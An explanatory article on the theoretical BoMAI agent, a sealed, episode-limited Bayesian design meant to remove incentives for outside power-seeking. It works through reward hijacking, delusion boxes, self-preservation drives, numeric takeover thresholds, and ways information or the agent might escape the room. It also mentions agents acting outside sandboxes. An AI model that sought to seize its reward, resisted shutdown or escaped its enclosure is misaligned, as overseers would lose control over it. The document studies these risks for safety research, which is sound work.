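# Boxed Myopic AI: the guarantee that a sealed, episodic Bayesian agent stops seeking outside power

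## Why a reward-maximising agent would seek power

Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI) is a theoretical design for an artificial agent. Its designers claim that it would learn to collect at least as much reward as a human in its place, and that in the long run it would have no reason to gain power over the world outside its room. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) give the fullest account of the design in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*. The design exists only as mathematics, since no computer could run it. It responds to an old worry that an agent learning from reward, if capable enough, might collect more reward by seizing the source than by doing the work people wanted from it.

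### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly chooses an action, and its environment responds with an observation and a reward, which here is a number between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that picks the next action from the history so far. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. For example, a program might print answers to questions on a screen. A person reads each answer and presses 1 if it is good or 0 if it is bad, and the program receives that number as its reward. The program has to learn from the rewards alone what makes an answer good.

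The method is attractive because one algorithm might work for every task. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) breaks the plan into three steps: build a reward signal that expresses people's satisfaction, design an algorithm that learns to maximise expected reward, and make sure that solving the task brings more reward than the agent could get in any other way. Designers of today's systems can usually manage the third step, or fix it when it fails, but it becomes difficult when an agent has more options than its designers can foresee.

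### Learning by Bayes' rule

A Bayesian agent starts with a set of world-models, hypotheses that give probabilities for the next observation and reward, given the history and an action. The agent assigns each world-model a prior probability. After every step, it multiplies each model's current probability by the likelihood, which is the probability that model gave to what happened, and rescales the results to get posterior probabilities that add up to 1.

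Suppose the program with the two keys can see the keyboard. Under world-model A, reward depends on the answer, and a good answer brings reward 1 with probability 0.9 and reward 0 with probability 0.1. Under world-model B, reward is the number on the pressed key. The program starts with a prior of 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B. Then it gives a good answer, but the person's finger slips onto the 0 key and the reward is 0. The slip is equally probable under both models, so only the reward shifts the odds between them. Multiplying each prior by the probability of that reward gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for A and 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 for B. Dividing each by their sum, 0.28, gives posteriors of about 0.29 for A and 0.71 for B. A second slip would raise B to about 0.96. Rounds without a slip favour B only slightly, because both models then predict nearly the same reward.

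### Solomonoff's prior and AIXI

A general agent needs a set of world-models wide enough to include a true one. One candidate is the set of all computer programs. The standard mathematical model of a program is the Turing machine, which has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. The table determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which state the machine enters next, based on the machine's current state and the symbol under the head. Turing machines can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. To turn one into a world-model, Cohen and colleagues give it four tapes: one listing the agent's actions, one of random bits, one for working, and one on which it writes observations and rewards. If a machine of this kind can simulate the real world, the set includes a model of the true environment.

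In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior over programs that favours short ones. A program q that is |q| bits long gets the weight 2^(−|q|), so a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth. The probability of a history h, in the form that Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, use, is a sum of such weights:

ξ(h) = Σ 2^(−|q|), taken over every program q that outputs the observations in h when it receives the actions in h.

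Each new observation rules out the programs that predicted something else. The remaining programs keep their relative weights, as Bayes' rule requires when each program makes a definite prediction.

No computer can calculate this prior. Adding up the weights requires knowing which programs reproduce the history, but some programs run forever without producing the next symbol, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that are just slow.

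A short proof also shows that no cleverer method can calculate ξ exactly, even if we leave out the actions. If some program could, we could use it to build another program, L bits long, that writes an endless string of 0s and 1s, always picking the next bit to which ξ gives the lower probability. Each step would at least halve the probability, so ξ would give the first n bits a probability of at most 2^(−n). But because a program of L bits writes the string, ξ must give every opening stretch of it at least 2^(−L). These bounds contradict each other once n is larger than L, so no program can calculate ξ exactly. A computer can still approach ξ from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding each program's weight when its output matches the string, but nobody can tell at any point how much is still missing.

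AIXI is Hutter's agent, and it plans with this prior. It scores an action a after history h as follows:

value(h, a) = Σ ξ(o, r | h, a) × [r + value of the best next action], summed over every possible observation o and reward r.

The same formula gives the value of the next action, and so on up to a fixed horizon. AIXI takes the action with the highest value. It is incomputable because its prior is, but theorists use it as an idealised model of what an agent with unlimited computing power would do.

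### Taking control of the reward

If AIXI replaced the program with the two keys, its world-models would cover every computable hypothesis, including one under which reward depends on which key is pressed on a certain computer. Cohen and colleagues argue that because this hypothesis is true, it would probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs, as world-model B did above. If some policy would then let AIXI take over the world and set its own reward to the maximum, AIXI would find that policy and follow it. People could take the keyboard back, so the policy would include neutralising them. This behaviour, called reward hijacking, is not a malfunction, because the agent is doing what the formula prescribes.

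Suppose, for illustration, that honest work earns an average reward of 0.7 per step, or 700 over a horizon of 1,000 steps. A takeover needs 100 steps of preparation that earn nothing, and if it succeeds it earns a reward of 1 for each of the remaining 900 steps. If a failed attempt earns nothing, the takeover is the better plan whenever its chance of success exceeds 700/900, or about 78 per cent. Over 100,000 steps the threshold falls to just above 70 per cent. Over 120 steps honest work is always better, since it earns 84 and a takeover could earn at most 20.

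The argument applies only if two conditions hold. First, the agent must have an available action that really would lead to control of the key. Weak agents lack one, which is why the scheme works for them in practice. Second, the agent must have learned the key-press hypothesis or something near it, and ordinary experience may be slow to separate that hypothesis from its rivals. Cohen and colleagues argue that no designer could close every loophole against an advanced agent that can gain arbitrary power. Careless design could still explain each of the many recorded cases in which an artificial optimiser exploited a badly specified objective.

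AIXI's definition places the agent outside its environment, where nothing can tamper with its inputs or code. In 2011 Ring and Orseau dropped that assumption. They gave the agent a "delusion box", a device that rewrites observations before they reach the agent, according to a program the agent supplies. A reward-maximising agent can set the box to deliver reward 1 forever. They calculate that it will do so, at the latest, once it assigns the box's existence a probability above 1/(2 − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward it expects without using the box. For r̄ = 0.5 the threshold is two thirds. The calculation favours honest work by assuming that, if there is no box, honest work earns the maximum reward and trying to use the box earns nothing.

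They compared this agent with three others. An agent that pursues a fixed goal defined by its observations also uses the box, and so does one that tries to predict its observations. An ideal knowledge-seeking agent does not use it consistently, because output it wrote itself teaches it little about the world.

An agent can fake its own input without having power over anybody. A reason to seek power appears once Ring and Orseau also let the environment alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, where the only alternative to the agent's own code is a fixed program that earns nothing, the optimal reward-maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to preserve its code. They mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways the goal-seeking agent might reach safety. Much of this is informal, and they label their results "statements" and "arguments", with proofs only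 where they could supply them. They also assume that the agent has a means of tampering with its input from the start, so their analysis is good evidence about what a reward-maximiser would do with such a means, but not about how hard it would be to get.

### How general the tendency is

The wider claim is that agents with very different goals would seek power, since power helps with nearly all of them. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against modification. Writers on AI call the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims are useful for so many final goals that most capable agents can be expected to adopt them. Omohundro also expects almost all systems to protect the instruments that measure their success from corruption,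 whereas Ring and Orseau's agent with the delusion box corrupts them at once. These accounts seem to conflict because the agents have different goals. An agent needs accurate instruments if it wants something in the world, but not if it wants a high reading. Both kinds of agent have a reason to stop people from interfering.

Omohundro argues informally that the drives are tendencies that will be present in systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted".

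Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove theorems about power-seeking in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They study Markov decision processes, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. They measure a state's power by how well an agent starting there can do, on average, across a range of reward functions. A small example shows how the proofs work. Suppose an agent reaches a fork where the left path leads to one final state and the right path leads to a choice of two. If rewards of 1, 2 and 3 are assigned to the three final states in every possible order, the best state is on the right in four of the six orders. An agent that cares only about where it ends up therefore goes right for most of these reward functions. Shutdown resembles the left path because it leads to a single state with no way out. Turner and colleagues prove that,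 for most reward functions, policies that maximise long-run average reward avoid such a state when several others are available.

These theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. They do not cover AIXI, which has to learn its environment from partial observations, although Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over. "Most" counts every rearrangement of a reward function equally, but designers do not choose rewards at random from those rearrangements. Power in the theorems means the agent's own range of options, and Turner and colleagues leave open when seeking it takes power away from others. The theorems therefore support the claim that staying switched on and keeping options open is often optimal. The further claim that the agent would attempt a takeover still rests on arguments like the one about the key.

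### What BoMAI claims

Omohundro's qualification leaves room for exceptions, and Cohen and colleagues offer BoMAI as one. BoMAI maximises the reward of one episode at a time, on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and opening the door ends the episode. It plans with its single most probable world-model, under a prior that penalises hypotheses for the memory they need while an episode is running. The guarantee holds if the true environment has nonzero prior probability and every sufficiently accurate world-model that ties reward to outside consequences of the episode's actions needs more memory than the true one. Under those assumptions, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with world-models in which power outside the room earns it nothing approaches 1 as the penalty grows more severe. BoMAI also calls on a human mentor less and less, and if the mentor's policy has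 nonzero prior probability, it learns to collect at least as much reward as the mentor.

Like AIXI, BoMAI would need far more computation than any real computer can provide. Cohen and colleagues argue that it is still worth studying because they can prove things about a fully specified algorithm, but not about an idea as vague as "future AI". They hope that practical systems could later use the features that make BoMAI safe.

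The design changed a good deal between versions. Cohen (2019) circulated a draft early that year in the forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* and offered cash prizes for the best comments by 1 April. The draft relied on four assumptions and described the agent as "benign" in the limit. A revised version, posted to the preprint server arXiv on 30 May 2019, used the narrower word "unambitious" because that was what the proof covered. By 17 February 2020, when Cohen announced publication at the AAAI conference, he had replaced the prior, dropped two of the assumptions and added the one about memory. The proceedings paper, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, is dated 3 April 2020. The journal version of 2021 moves the main proofs and an empirical check of the memory assumption into the main text and adds variants of the agent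 for other uses. Objections from the spring of 2019 therefore concern an agent with a different prior, and some no longer apply as stated.

The construction has five steps:

1. Seal the computer and the operator in a room, so that nothing the agent does can affect the outside world before the door opens.
2. Restrict the agent's objective to the reward of the current episode, all of which it has received by then.
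3. Choose a class of Turing machines as world-models and a prior that penalises memory use during an episode.
4. Let the mentor choose the actions for some whole episodes, with a probability that rises with how much the agent expects to learn.
5. Prove that the agent's reward catches up with the mentor's, and that its most probable world-model eventually gives it no reason to shape the outside world.

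## Sealing the room and limiting the objective to one episode

The first two steps of the construction, the sealed room and the episodic objective, settle where BoMAI runs and what it maximises.

### How an episode runs

An episode is a run of m timesteps during which the door stays shut. At each timestep, BoMAI's action is a text string of limited length, which appears on a screen. The operator reads it, types a reply, which is BoMAI's observation, and enters a reward between 0 and 1. The computer has no connection to the outside world. It runs a formally verified operating system, which means there is a mathematical proof that the code does what its specification requires.

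The operator can press a button to leave at any time, but the door unlocks only after the computer completes the episode. To do this, the computer gives BoMAI an empty observation and a reward of 0 for each remaining timestep. A time limit keeps an episode from lasting forever. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode.

Cohen and colleagues put a human operator in the room because nobody knows how to write a program that rewards a good argument or a promising research agenda. They do not regard the operator as a safety measure, and for simpler tasks a machine could give the rewards. In the forum discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen imagines a machine that reads BoMAI's text as a sequence of amino acids, synthesises the protein, measures some feature of it and sets the reward accordingly. He notes that this example draws attention back to how well the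 room is sealed.

The rule about zeros can favor bad advice. A commenter in the same discussion imagined an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they call for emergency treatment. If the right answer is yes, BoMAI does better to answer no, because an operator who rushes to hospital ends the episode and makes the remaining rewards zero. The commenter later suggested letting the operator enter one total reward at any point, and Cohen agreed that a single reward could end the episode. This would let an operator reward good advice before leaving.

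### The episodic objective

BoMAI chooses a policy at the start of each episode. If the timesteps of episode i run from 0 to m − 1, the value of a policy π under a world-model ν, from timestep j onwards, is

V(π, ν, h) = E[ r(i, j) + r(i, j+1) + … + r(i, m−1) | h ].

Here h is the whole history up to that point, and E is the expected value when π picks the actions and ν generates the observations and rewards. At timestep 0, BoMAI finds a policy with the highest value under its most probable world-model and follows that policy to the end of the episode, unless the mentor has control.

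The sum ends at r(i, m−1), so rewards from episode i + 1 get no weight, and this is the only sense in which BoMAI is "myopic". Within an episode, it plans ahead like any other reward-maximiser and will accept a low reward at timestep 3 to get higher ones later. It also remembers and learns from all earlier episodes, since h contains them.

### What an action can affect

Cohen and colleagues represent the setup as a causal influence diagram, using notation from Tom Everitt and colleagues. Each node stands for a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means the second depends directly on the first. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows leading into it. Once we know their values, we can learn nothing more about the node from any other node except its descendants.

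We can trace the effects of a single action in episode i:

1. The action affects the room, because the operator reads the text and reacts to it.
2. The room determines the observation and reward that the operator enters. It also affects what the room will be like at later timesteps, so an action can raise later rewards in the same episode.
3. After the episode ends, the operator can walk out, and the room can affect the outside world for the first time.
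4. When an operator comes back in, the outside world can affect the room in episode i + 1, and through it the rewards of that episode.

An agent has a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows in the causal diagram leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward it is maximising. BoMAI's actions in episode i can affect the outside world only once the door opens, and by then the episode's last reward has arrived. Those outside effects can change only the rewards of later episodes, which BoMAI does not maximise. Gaining power in the outside world therefore cannot raise BoMAI's reward for the current episode. In Everitt's terminology, BoMAI has no "actionable intervention incentive" on the outside world.

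Step 2 contains a path through the operator, so BoMAI has good reason to influence the person in the room. The argument also holds if BoMAI knows about the outside world. A capable agent would infer that this world exists without ever observing it, since events there between episodes change the room.

The diagram shows the actual dependencies, but BoMAI plans with a world-model it has learned. Cohen and colleagues warn that a diagram with good properties therefore does not guarantee a well-behaved agent. For example, a world-model might equate reward with the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could alter after the door opens. Sealing the room cannot rule out that belief, so they rely on the prior to do so.

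### A takeover plan with numbers

Suppose an episode has ten timesteps and BoMAI earns a reward of 0.7 at each by working honestly. It has found a message that would make the operator leave after the fourth timestep and start a takeover. If the takeover succeeds, BoMAI earns the maximum of 10 in each of the next 999 episodes. If it fails, BoMAI still earns 7 in each.

| | Honest work | Takeover succeeds | Takeover fails |
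|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in this episode | 7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Reward in 999 later episodes | 6,993 | 9,990 | 6,993 |

BoMAI considers only the first row. The plan earns 2.8 instead of 7 whether or not it succeeds, so BoMAI rejects it.

For an agent that counts both rows, the plan gives up 4.2 now for a chance of gaining 2,997 later, so it is worthwhile if its probability of success is above 4.2/2,997, or about 0.14 per cent. The threshold is this low because a failed attempt loses nothing beyond the 4.2. If people responded to a failed attempt by switching the agent off for good, the agent would also lose all the later reward, and the threshold would rise to about 70 per cent. The threat of shutdown therefore deters a far-sighted agent only while the agent's estimate of its chance of success is below that threshold.

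The argument holds without the loss of 4.2. If the message came at the tenth timestep, the operator would leave on time and the plan would earn 7, the same as honest work. BoMAI would then be indifferent between sending the message and working honestly, and its definition lets it break ties arbitrarily. An agent that gave later episodes even a tiny positive weight would break this tie in favour of the takeover, so the weight has to be exactly zero. A steep discount on future reward would not be enough.

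Indifference to the outside world is a weaker property than an aversion to harming it. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen argues informally that surprising outcomes tend to happen when something is optimising for them, and that by default we should not expect them otherwise. This is plausible for a takeover, which takes a long series of well-chosen steps, but less reassuring for harm that could follow from a single bad idea that someone takes out of the room.

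Limiting the objective to one episode removes the incentive to seek outside power only if the room is also sealed. If the 1,000 timesteps of the earlier takeover example were one episode, and the agent could act on the outside world while the door was shut, an episodic agent would face the same choice as before, with the same threshold of about 78 per cent.

### Copies of the agent and trades between episodes

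So far we have assumed that an action matters only through what it causes, and that each episode happens once. One commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* questioned both assumptions.

The first worry was that the agent might trade across episodes. Suppose that in each episode it could give up 1 unit of reward to leave something in the outside world that adds 3 units to the next episode's reward. If it did this in every episode, each would come out 2 units ahead. The agent in episode 117 might reason that the agent in episodes 116 and 118 runs the same algorithm and will make the same choice, so giving up 1 unit in effect gains it 3. Theorists call this acausal trade because neither party's choice causes the other's. A chain of these trades could produce long-term plans in an agent whose objective covers only one episode.

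Cohen replied that BoMAI is a causal decision theorist, meaning it rates actions only by what they would cause. The formula supports this. By the time episode 117 starts, episode 116 is part of the history h, and nothing BoMAI does can change it. Giving up 1 unit only lowers the sum by 1.

The commenter then pointed out that causal decision theorists sometimes have a reason to build successors that reason differently, and that such a successor might be willing to trade. Someone replied that BoMAI could build one only by persuading the operator to do it, and the operator would first have to leave the room, which ends the episode.

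The second worry, about copies, was harder to dismiss. Suppose episode 117 is heading for a total reward of 2. BoMAI writes something that leads people to run the same episode 99 more times on other machines, with a total reward of 10 each time. If the agent could not tell which of the 100 runs it was in, it might consider each equally likely. By influencing the outside world, it would then have raised its expected reward from 2 to (2 + 99 × 10)/100 = 9.92.

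Cohen first answered that in BoMAI's world-models episode 117 is one particular stretch of the input and output tapes, so it never happens twice. The commenter replied that the agent could care only about the current run and still want to make it likely that this run is one of the good ones. Cohen granted that somebody could construct a world-model in which reward means the reward of a randomly chosen run, but he gave two reasons for not treating it as a new problem. First, the copies could exist only after the operator had left, so the world-model has the same form as the one about altered memory, and a defence against one should work against the other. Second, experience would rule out that world-model if two runs ever received different observations or rewards.

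This reply moves the difficulty from BoMAI's objective to its beliefs. The episodic formula prevents BoMAI from gaining from copies only if BoMAI plans with a world-model in which reward is what the operator enters in this room during this episode.

Another commenter suggested that BoMAI might hide code in a long output to spread copies of itself, because knowing that it would one day dominate the universe could feel rewarding now. Cohen saw no connection between that and an agent that picks actions to maximise the current episode's reward. Cohen is right on this point, because the formula counts only the rewards the agent receives and has no term for anticipation.

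### A design for the room

All of this requires a room that keeps information in. Cohen first described one in the forum thread, in response to doubts about leaks, and Cohen and colleagues gave a fuller design in an appendix. They call it elaborate but well within the budget of a nation or a large company.

The operator sits in a glass box. A near-vacuum surrounds it, followed by a concrete box, a second near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage (a conducting shell that blocks electromagnetic radiation). Every layer has an airtight door. The computer sits in the inner wall of the inner concrete box, where the operator can see the screen through the glass but cannot reach the hardware. The operator types by blocking laser beams that cross the glass box, which has no keyboard. One beam is the button that opens the door.

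Sensors monitor the pressure in both near-vacuums. If the pressure rises in either one, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues put the operator's occupational hazard far below a coal miner's or an astronaut's. Blocking the door beam disarms the explosives, fills the near-vacuums with air and unlocks the doors.

Their analysis rests on three assumptions:

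1. Information can cross space only by matter waves (sound and other vibrations), packets of matter, light or gravitational waves.
2. The operator cannot start a nuclear reaction using only their body and clothes.
3. The operator cannot control their own emission of any massive particles that pass through glass.

They argue from these that a suitable room would keep the operator from sending more than X bits to the outside during an episode. They do not give X a value or claim that it could be zero.

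Vibration is the hardest channel to close. Unless the room is in orbit, something solid has to hold up the glass box, and vibrations can travel through it. The second assumption limits the energy the operator can put into a signal. Very low frequencies cannot carry much information before the episode ends, and the operator lacks the energy to produce very high ones, so the support only has to handle the limited band in between. Cohen and colleagues divide the support into two parts. The part next to the glass weakens vibrations, for example by detecting a sound wave and producing an opposite wave further along to cancel it. The part next to the concrete adds random noise across the whole band, strong enough to mask any vibrations that get through.

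Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, which the appendix does not use, shows roughly how well noise can limit communication. The capacity in bits per second is B × log₂(1 + S/N), where B is the bandwidth in hertz, S the signal power and N the noise power. With a bandwidth of 1,000 hertz and noise a billion times as powerful as the signal, the channel can carry about 1.4 millionths of a bit per second, or about a twentieth of a bit over a ten-hour episode. This total grows in proportion to the length of the episode, so longer episodes need a better-isolated room to keep it equally low.

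The other channels are easier to rule out. Anything solid that left the glass box would have to break the glass, which would let air into the near-vacuum and set off the explosives. The Faraday cage blocks electromagnetic radiation at the relevant frequencies. Gravitational waves from a moving human body are far too weak for any detector made of known materials to pick up.

Cohen and colleagues even consider particles that pass through the room from outside. A human body blocks slightly more neutrinos than air does, so a perfect detector outside could in theory locate the operator, who could then send messages by moving about. But a typical person stops only one neutrino every few years. Muons, the other naturally occurring particles that would get through, are easier to stop, and a layer of lead on the outer wall would be enough.

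The appendix sketches a design, with no prototype or measurements. Cohen and colleagues say they have not rigorously solved how to engineer the part that weakens vibrations. The analysis also covers only a person and their clothes. A machine that synthesised proteins would bring in chemicals, heat and moving parts, so someone would have to analyse the channels again.

### Doubts about the seal

One participant in the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* called the design "pretty thorough from an engineering standpoint" but still would not trust it to hold a superintelligent AI. Part of the objection was that the room needs a computer, a power supply, cooling, fresh air and some means of input and output. The agent might use any of this equipment that is inside the layers as a tool, and any that is outside is a possible leak.

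Cohen answered every item on the objector's list, though he did not do the calculations. The computer and its power supply sit in the inner concrete wall, with a near-vacuum between them and the operator. An oxygen tank could provide air, and perhaps ice on the floor could provide cooling. The second near-vacuum and the Faraday cage would block any sound and light from the computer, and a cap on its power would limit how much noise the designers need to add.

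The same participant also raised the possibility of unknown channels, which could be dangerous even without a human listener because an agent might use them to move matter or reach another channel. Cohen had argued that nobody outside could pick up a kind of signal they did not know existed, and that if physicists ever discovered a new way to send information, people could shut BoMAI down or rebuild the room. His argument answers the concern about messages to people, but not the concern about moving matter.

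Cohen also said he was content to rely on a proof that escape is physically impossible. The objector replied that such a proof would depend on a model of physics, and that a superintelligent agent might understand physics better than its designers. Cohen accepted that the proof would be conditional, but he thought it extremely likely that an isolated human or computer with limited energy could send information only through the channels he had listed. Arguments about glass and concrete cannot test that judgement, because every bound in the appendix assumes the list is complete.

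The diagram narrows the danger somewhat. A leak gives BoMAI a motive to seek outside power only if something can come back through it and raise a reward before the episode ends. Anyone who tried to break in and reach the operator would disturb a near-vacuum, which would destroy the computer. But an unknown channel that acted directly on the computer or the operator would bypass these defences.

The objector also argued that a box need not be secure if the AI inside does not want to get out, and that the AI need not be safe if it cannot get out. BoMAI seemed to fit the first case as long as influencing the operator was easier than escaping, so its box could be imperfect. Cohen rejected this reasoning in a related exchange, saying that BoMAI lacks outside goals "if and only if the box is secure". It has no motive to escape because nothing outside can affect its reward before the episode ends.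 If there were a hole in the wall, it might acquire such a motive.

In that exchange, the other side argued that an AI has more reason to try other routes, such as manipulating the computer's circuits, when its operator is hard to influence, and that a door with a kill switch would not hold a superintelligent AI. Cohen replied that if this was right, the setup was not safe. The argument about outside power therefore depends on a physical claim about the room, which engineers could partly test by building it and trying to get signals out.

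Developers today usually confine an AI agent in a sandbox, a software environment meant to limit which files, programs and networks the agent can reach. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents under test had acted outside enclosures meant to isolate them. An ordinary sandbox is therefore not equivalent to the sealed room merely because its designers intended it to be closed. A sandboxed agent can also act more directly. BoMAI can only show text to a person, who has to leave the room before anything happens outside, whereas an agent in a sandbox often issues commands that a computer carries out at once. If one of those commands reaches the outside, its effects can return within the same episode, so even an agent that cares only about that episode can gain from them.

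## Choosing the hypotheses and penalising memory

Even in a perfectly sealed room, BoMAI could plan with a world-model in which outside power brings it high reward. The third step of the construction is therefore to choose a set of world-models, and a prior over them, that should keep BoMAI from planning with such a model.

### Two models of where reward comes from

A world-model outputs a number for the reward at every timestep, but nothing in the model says what that number stands for in the real world. In the May 2019 version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues wrote out two programs that interpret it differently:

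- The operator model, ν*, simulates the world until the simulated operator enters a reward, and outputs that reward.
- The memory model, ν†, simulates the world until a year after the timestep, and outputs whatever reward the simulated computer then has stored for that timestep.

As long as nobody alters the stored rewards, the two programs output the same numbers. Bayes' rule then multiplies their probabilities by the same likelihood at every step, so the ratio between them stays as it was in the prior, however many episodes pass. The programs disagree only off-policy, about what would happen if BoMAI did something that led to tampering.

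That disagreement is enough to change BoMAI's plans. Suppose that in the earlier ten-timestep episode, where honest work earns a total reward of 7, BoMAI can show the operator a message at the last timestep without losing any reward. The message could lead the operator, after leaving, to set up an outside agent that gains power and changes all ten stored rewards to 1. Under ν*, the expected total is 7 with or without the message. Under ν†, sending the message raises it to 7 + 3p, where p is the chance that the edit happens within the year, so BoMAI sends it however small p is. The sealed door does not remove this incentive, because under ν† the reward is not final until long after the door has opened.

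The memory model, ν†, does harm only if it is BoMAI's most probable model. An agent that averaged over all its models would be more vulnerable, because ν† would break the tie between 7 and 7 in favour of the message even with a weight of one in ten billion.

The designers cannot just delete ν† and similar models from the set of hypotheses. The set has to include a model of the true environment, which nobody knows how to write down, so it must contain a vast number of programs. Cohen and colleagues treat these programs as black boxes, and a programmer could not expect to find a variable labelled "operator" or "memory" in them. The designers need a property they can define for every program and that tends to accompany the wrong interpretation of reward. They chose the amount of memory a program uses during an episode.

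One commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* doubted that the design needed any such device. The commenter argued that if BoMAI acted on ν† and no tampering followed, ν† would lose probability for its wrong prediction. This could happen only finitely often, so BoMAI would eventually stop acting on ν†. Cohen replied that he wanted a result that did not depend on dangerous behaviour along the way, so the off-policy predictions had to become accurate without BoMAI testing them. The commenter's argument also works only if the tampering fails. If it succeeded, BoMAI's record would contain the altered rewards, as ν† predicted, and the next update would favour ν†.

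### A machine with two work tapes

The Turing machines described earlier had one working tape. In the later design, Cohen and colleagues split it into a bounded tape and an unbounded one, and restrict when the machine can use each.

| Tape | Contents | During an episode | Between episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | BoMAI's actions, one per cell | The head moves right to read the next action | Moving the head starts the next episode |
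| Noise | An endless row of random bits | Readable | Readable |
| Output | Observations and rewards, in binary | The machine can write | Locked |
| Bounded work tape | ℓ cells | Available | Available |
| Unbounded work tape | As many cells as the machine needs | The head cannot move | Available |

With episodes of three timesteps, a machine runs as follows:

1. It starts between episodes, with the action head on a dummy cell numbered 0. It can use both work tapes for as many steps as it likes, but it cannot write any output.
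2. The action head moves to cell 1 and reads BoMAI's first action. This starts the episode and locks the head of the unbounded tape in place.
3. The machine works out the effect of the action on its ℓ cells and writes some bits on the output tape. When the action head moves to cell 2, a fixed code translates those bits into the first observation and reward.
4. The machine handles the actions in cells 2 and 3 in the same way.
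5. Cell 3 is the last of the episode, so when the action head would next move right, the machine enters the phase between episodes instead. The output tape locks and the unbounded tape unlocks. The bits for the third reward are already on the output tape, and the machine can no longer change them.
6. When the machine has finished its work between episodes, the action head moves to cell 4 and the next episode begins.

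If we run the machine again with the same actions and fresh random bits, it may output something else. The world-model's probability for a sequence of observations and rewards is the probability that the machine outputs that sequence. The code can translate any string of bits, so every machine of this kind counts as a world-model, including useless ones. If a machine gets stuck and never reads another action, it counts as predicting a null observation forever. The operator cannot enter that observation, so the next reply refutes the model.

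### Where each model keeps the outside world

The operator model can use this layout efficiently. During an episode, it needs only the state of the room on its bounded tape: the operator, the screen and whatever else affects the next reply. Nothing outside can affect the room while the door is shut, so the model leaves its description of the outside world unchanged on the unbounded tape until after the last reward. It then simulates what happened outside during the episode, followed by the operator's exit and later events up to the start of the next episode. Finally, it copies the new state of the room onto the bounded tape's ℓ cells.

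Cohen and colleagues describe such a model as treating the outside world as "frozen" during the episode. The model can still be fully accurate, since it only postpones part of the calculation. The true environment still fits, however large the outside world is, because only the room counts towards ℓ. This saving depends on the seal. If information leaked in during the episode, a model that postponed computing the outside world would make wrong predictions about the room.

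In the memory model, the third reward depends on what happens during the year after the door opens. The machine has to write that reward before the unbounded tape unlocks, so it has to simulate that year on its ℓ cells, alongside the room.

Doing the work in advance is also hard. Between episodes, the machine could use the unbounded tape to calculate what the computer's memory would end up holding after every sequence of actions BoMAI might take. But it cannot move the head along that tape during the episode, so it would have to copy a table of the results onto the bounded tape beforehand. With ten possible messages and ten timesteps, the table would have ten billion rows. A cruder summary of the outside world might take far fewer cells, and the guarantee depends on the assumption that no such summary is accurate enough to compete.

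### The prior and an example

A machine can also store information in its current state, without using a tape. If it has S states, being in one of them rather than another records log₂ S bits, so a machine with 1,024 states has the equivalent of ten extra cells. The journal version counts both kinds of memory:

Space(ν) = ℓ + log₂ S

The prior probability of a world-model is then

w(ν) ∝ β^Space(ν) / (S² × N_S),

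where N_S is the number of machines with S states and β lies between 0 and 1. Dividing by N_S shares a fixed amount of probability among all machines of the same size, so machines with many states each get very little. The factor S² reduces the share of larger sizes further. The paper's own table of notation gives a simpler version, proportional to β^ℓ, which leaves open how the prior depends on the machine.

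Suppose ν* needs 40 cells of space and ν† needs 45. Real figures would be enormously larger, but only the difference affects the comparison. The penalty multiplies the prior ratio of ν† to ν* by β⁵, which is 1/32 if β = 0.5 and 10⁻¹⁰ if β = 0.01. Ordinary evidence never changes this ratio.

The memory model can still have the larger prior weight if the rest of the prior favours its machine. Suppose N_S grows a thousandfold with each extra state, and the machine for ν† has four states fewer than the machine for ν*. Ignoring the small effect of S², this gives ν† an advantage of 10¹², so at β = 0.01 its prior weight is still 100 times that of ν*. At β = 0.001 the penalty is 10⁻¹⁵, and ν* has 1,000 times the weight of ν†. For any one such pair, a small enough β puts ν* ahead, but BoMAI considers infinitely many models, and the proof must cover all of them at once.

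A severe penalty can make the prior strongly favour a crude model over ν*. Suppose a third model represents the operator as a simple pattern of replies and needs only 10 cells. The prior favours it over ν* by a factor of β⁻³⁰. If ν* assigns twice as much probability as this model to what actually happens at each timestep, the evidence for ν* relative to the crude model doubles each time and eventually outweighs the prior.

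| β | Prior of ν† relative to ν*, from the space penalty | Timesteps before ν* catches up with the crude model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/32 | about 30 |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | about 100 |
| 0.01 | 10⁻¹⁰ | about 200 |

The penalty lowers a model's prior weight only once, whereas evidence accumulates for as long as BoMAI runs. A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* made the same point about an earlier prior that penalised running time. A small β therefore delays learning without preventing it, and until then BoMAI plans with cruder models.

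### Earlier priors based on running time

The first versions of BoMAI penalised the number of computation steps a model takes per episode. On its own, this penalty does not disadvantage ν†, because over many episodes ν† simulates the same stretch of history as ν*, only a year ahead. It predicts BoMAI's next actions as it goes, and as long as the predictions are right, it never repeats work. Getting a year ahead takes a fixed number of extra steps, which the design permitted by giving every model a fixed allowance of extra steps over its lifetime.

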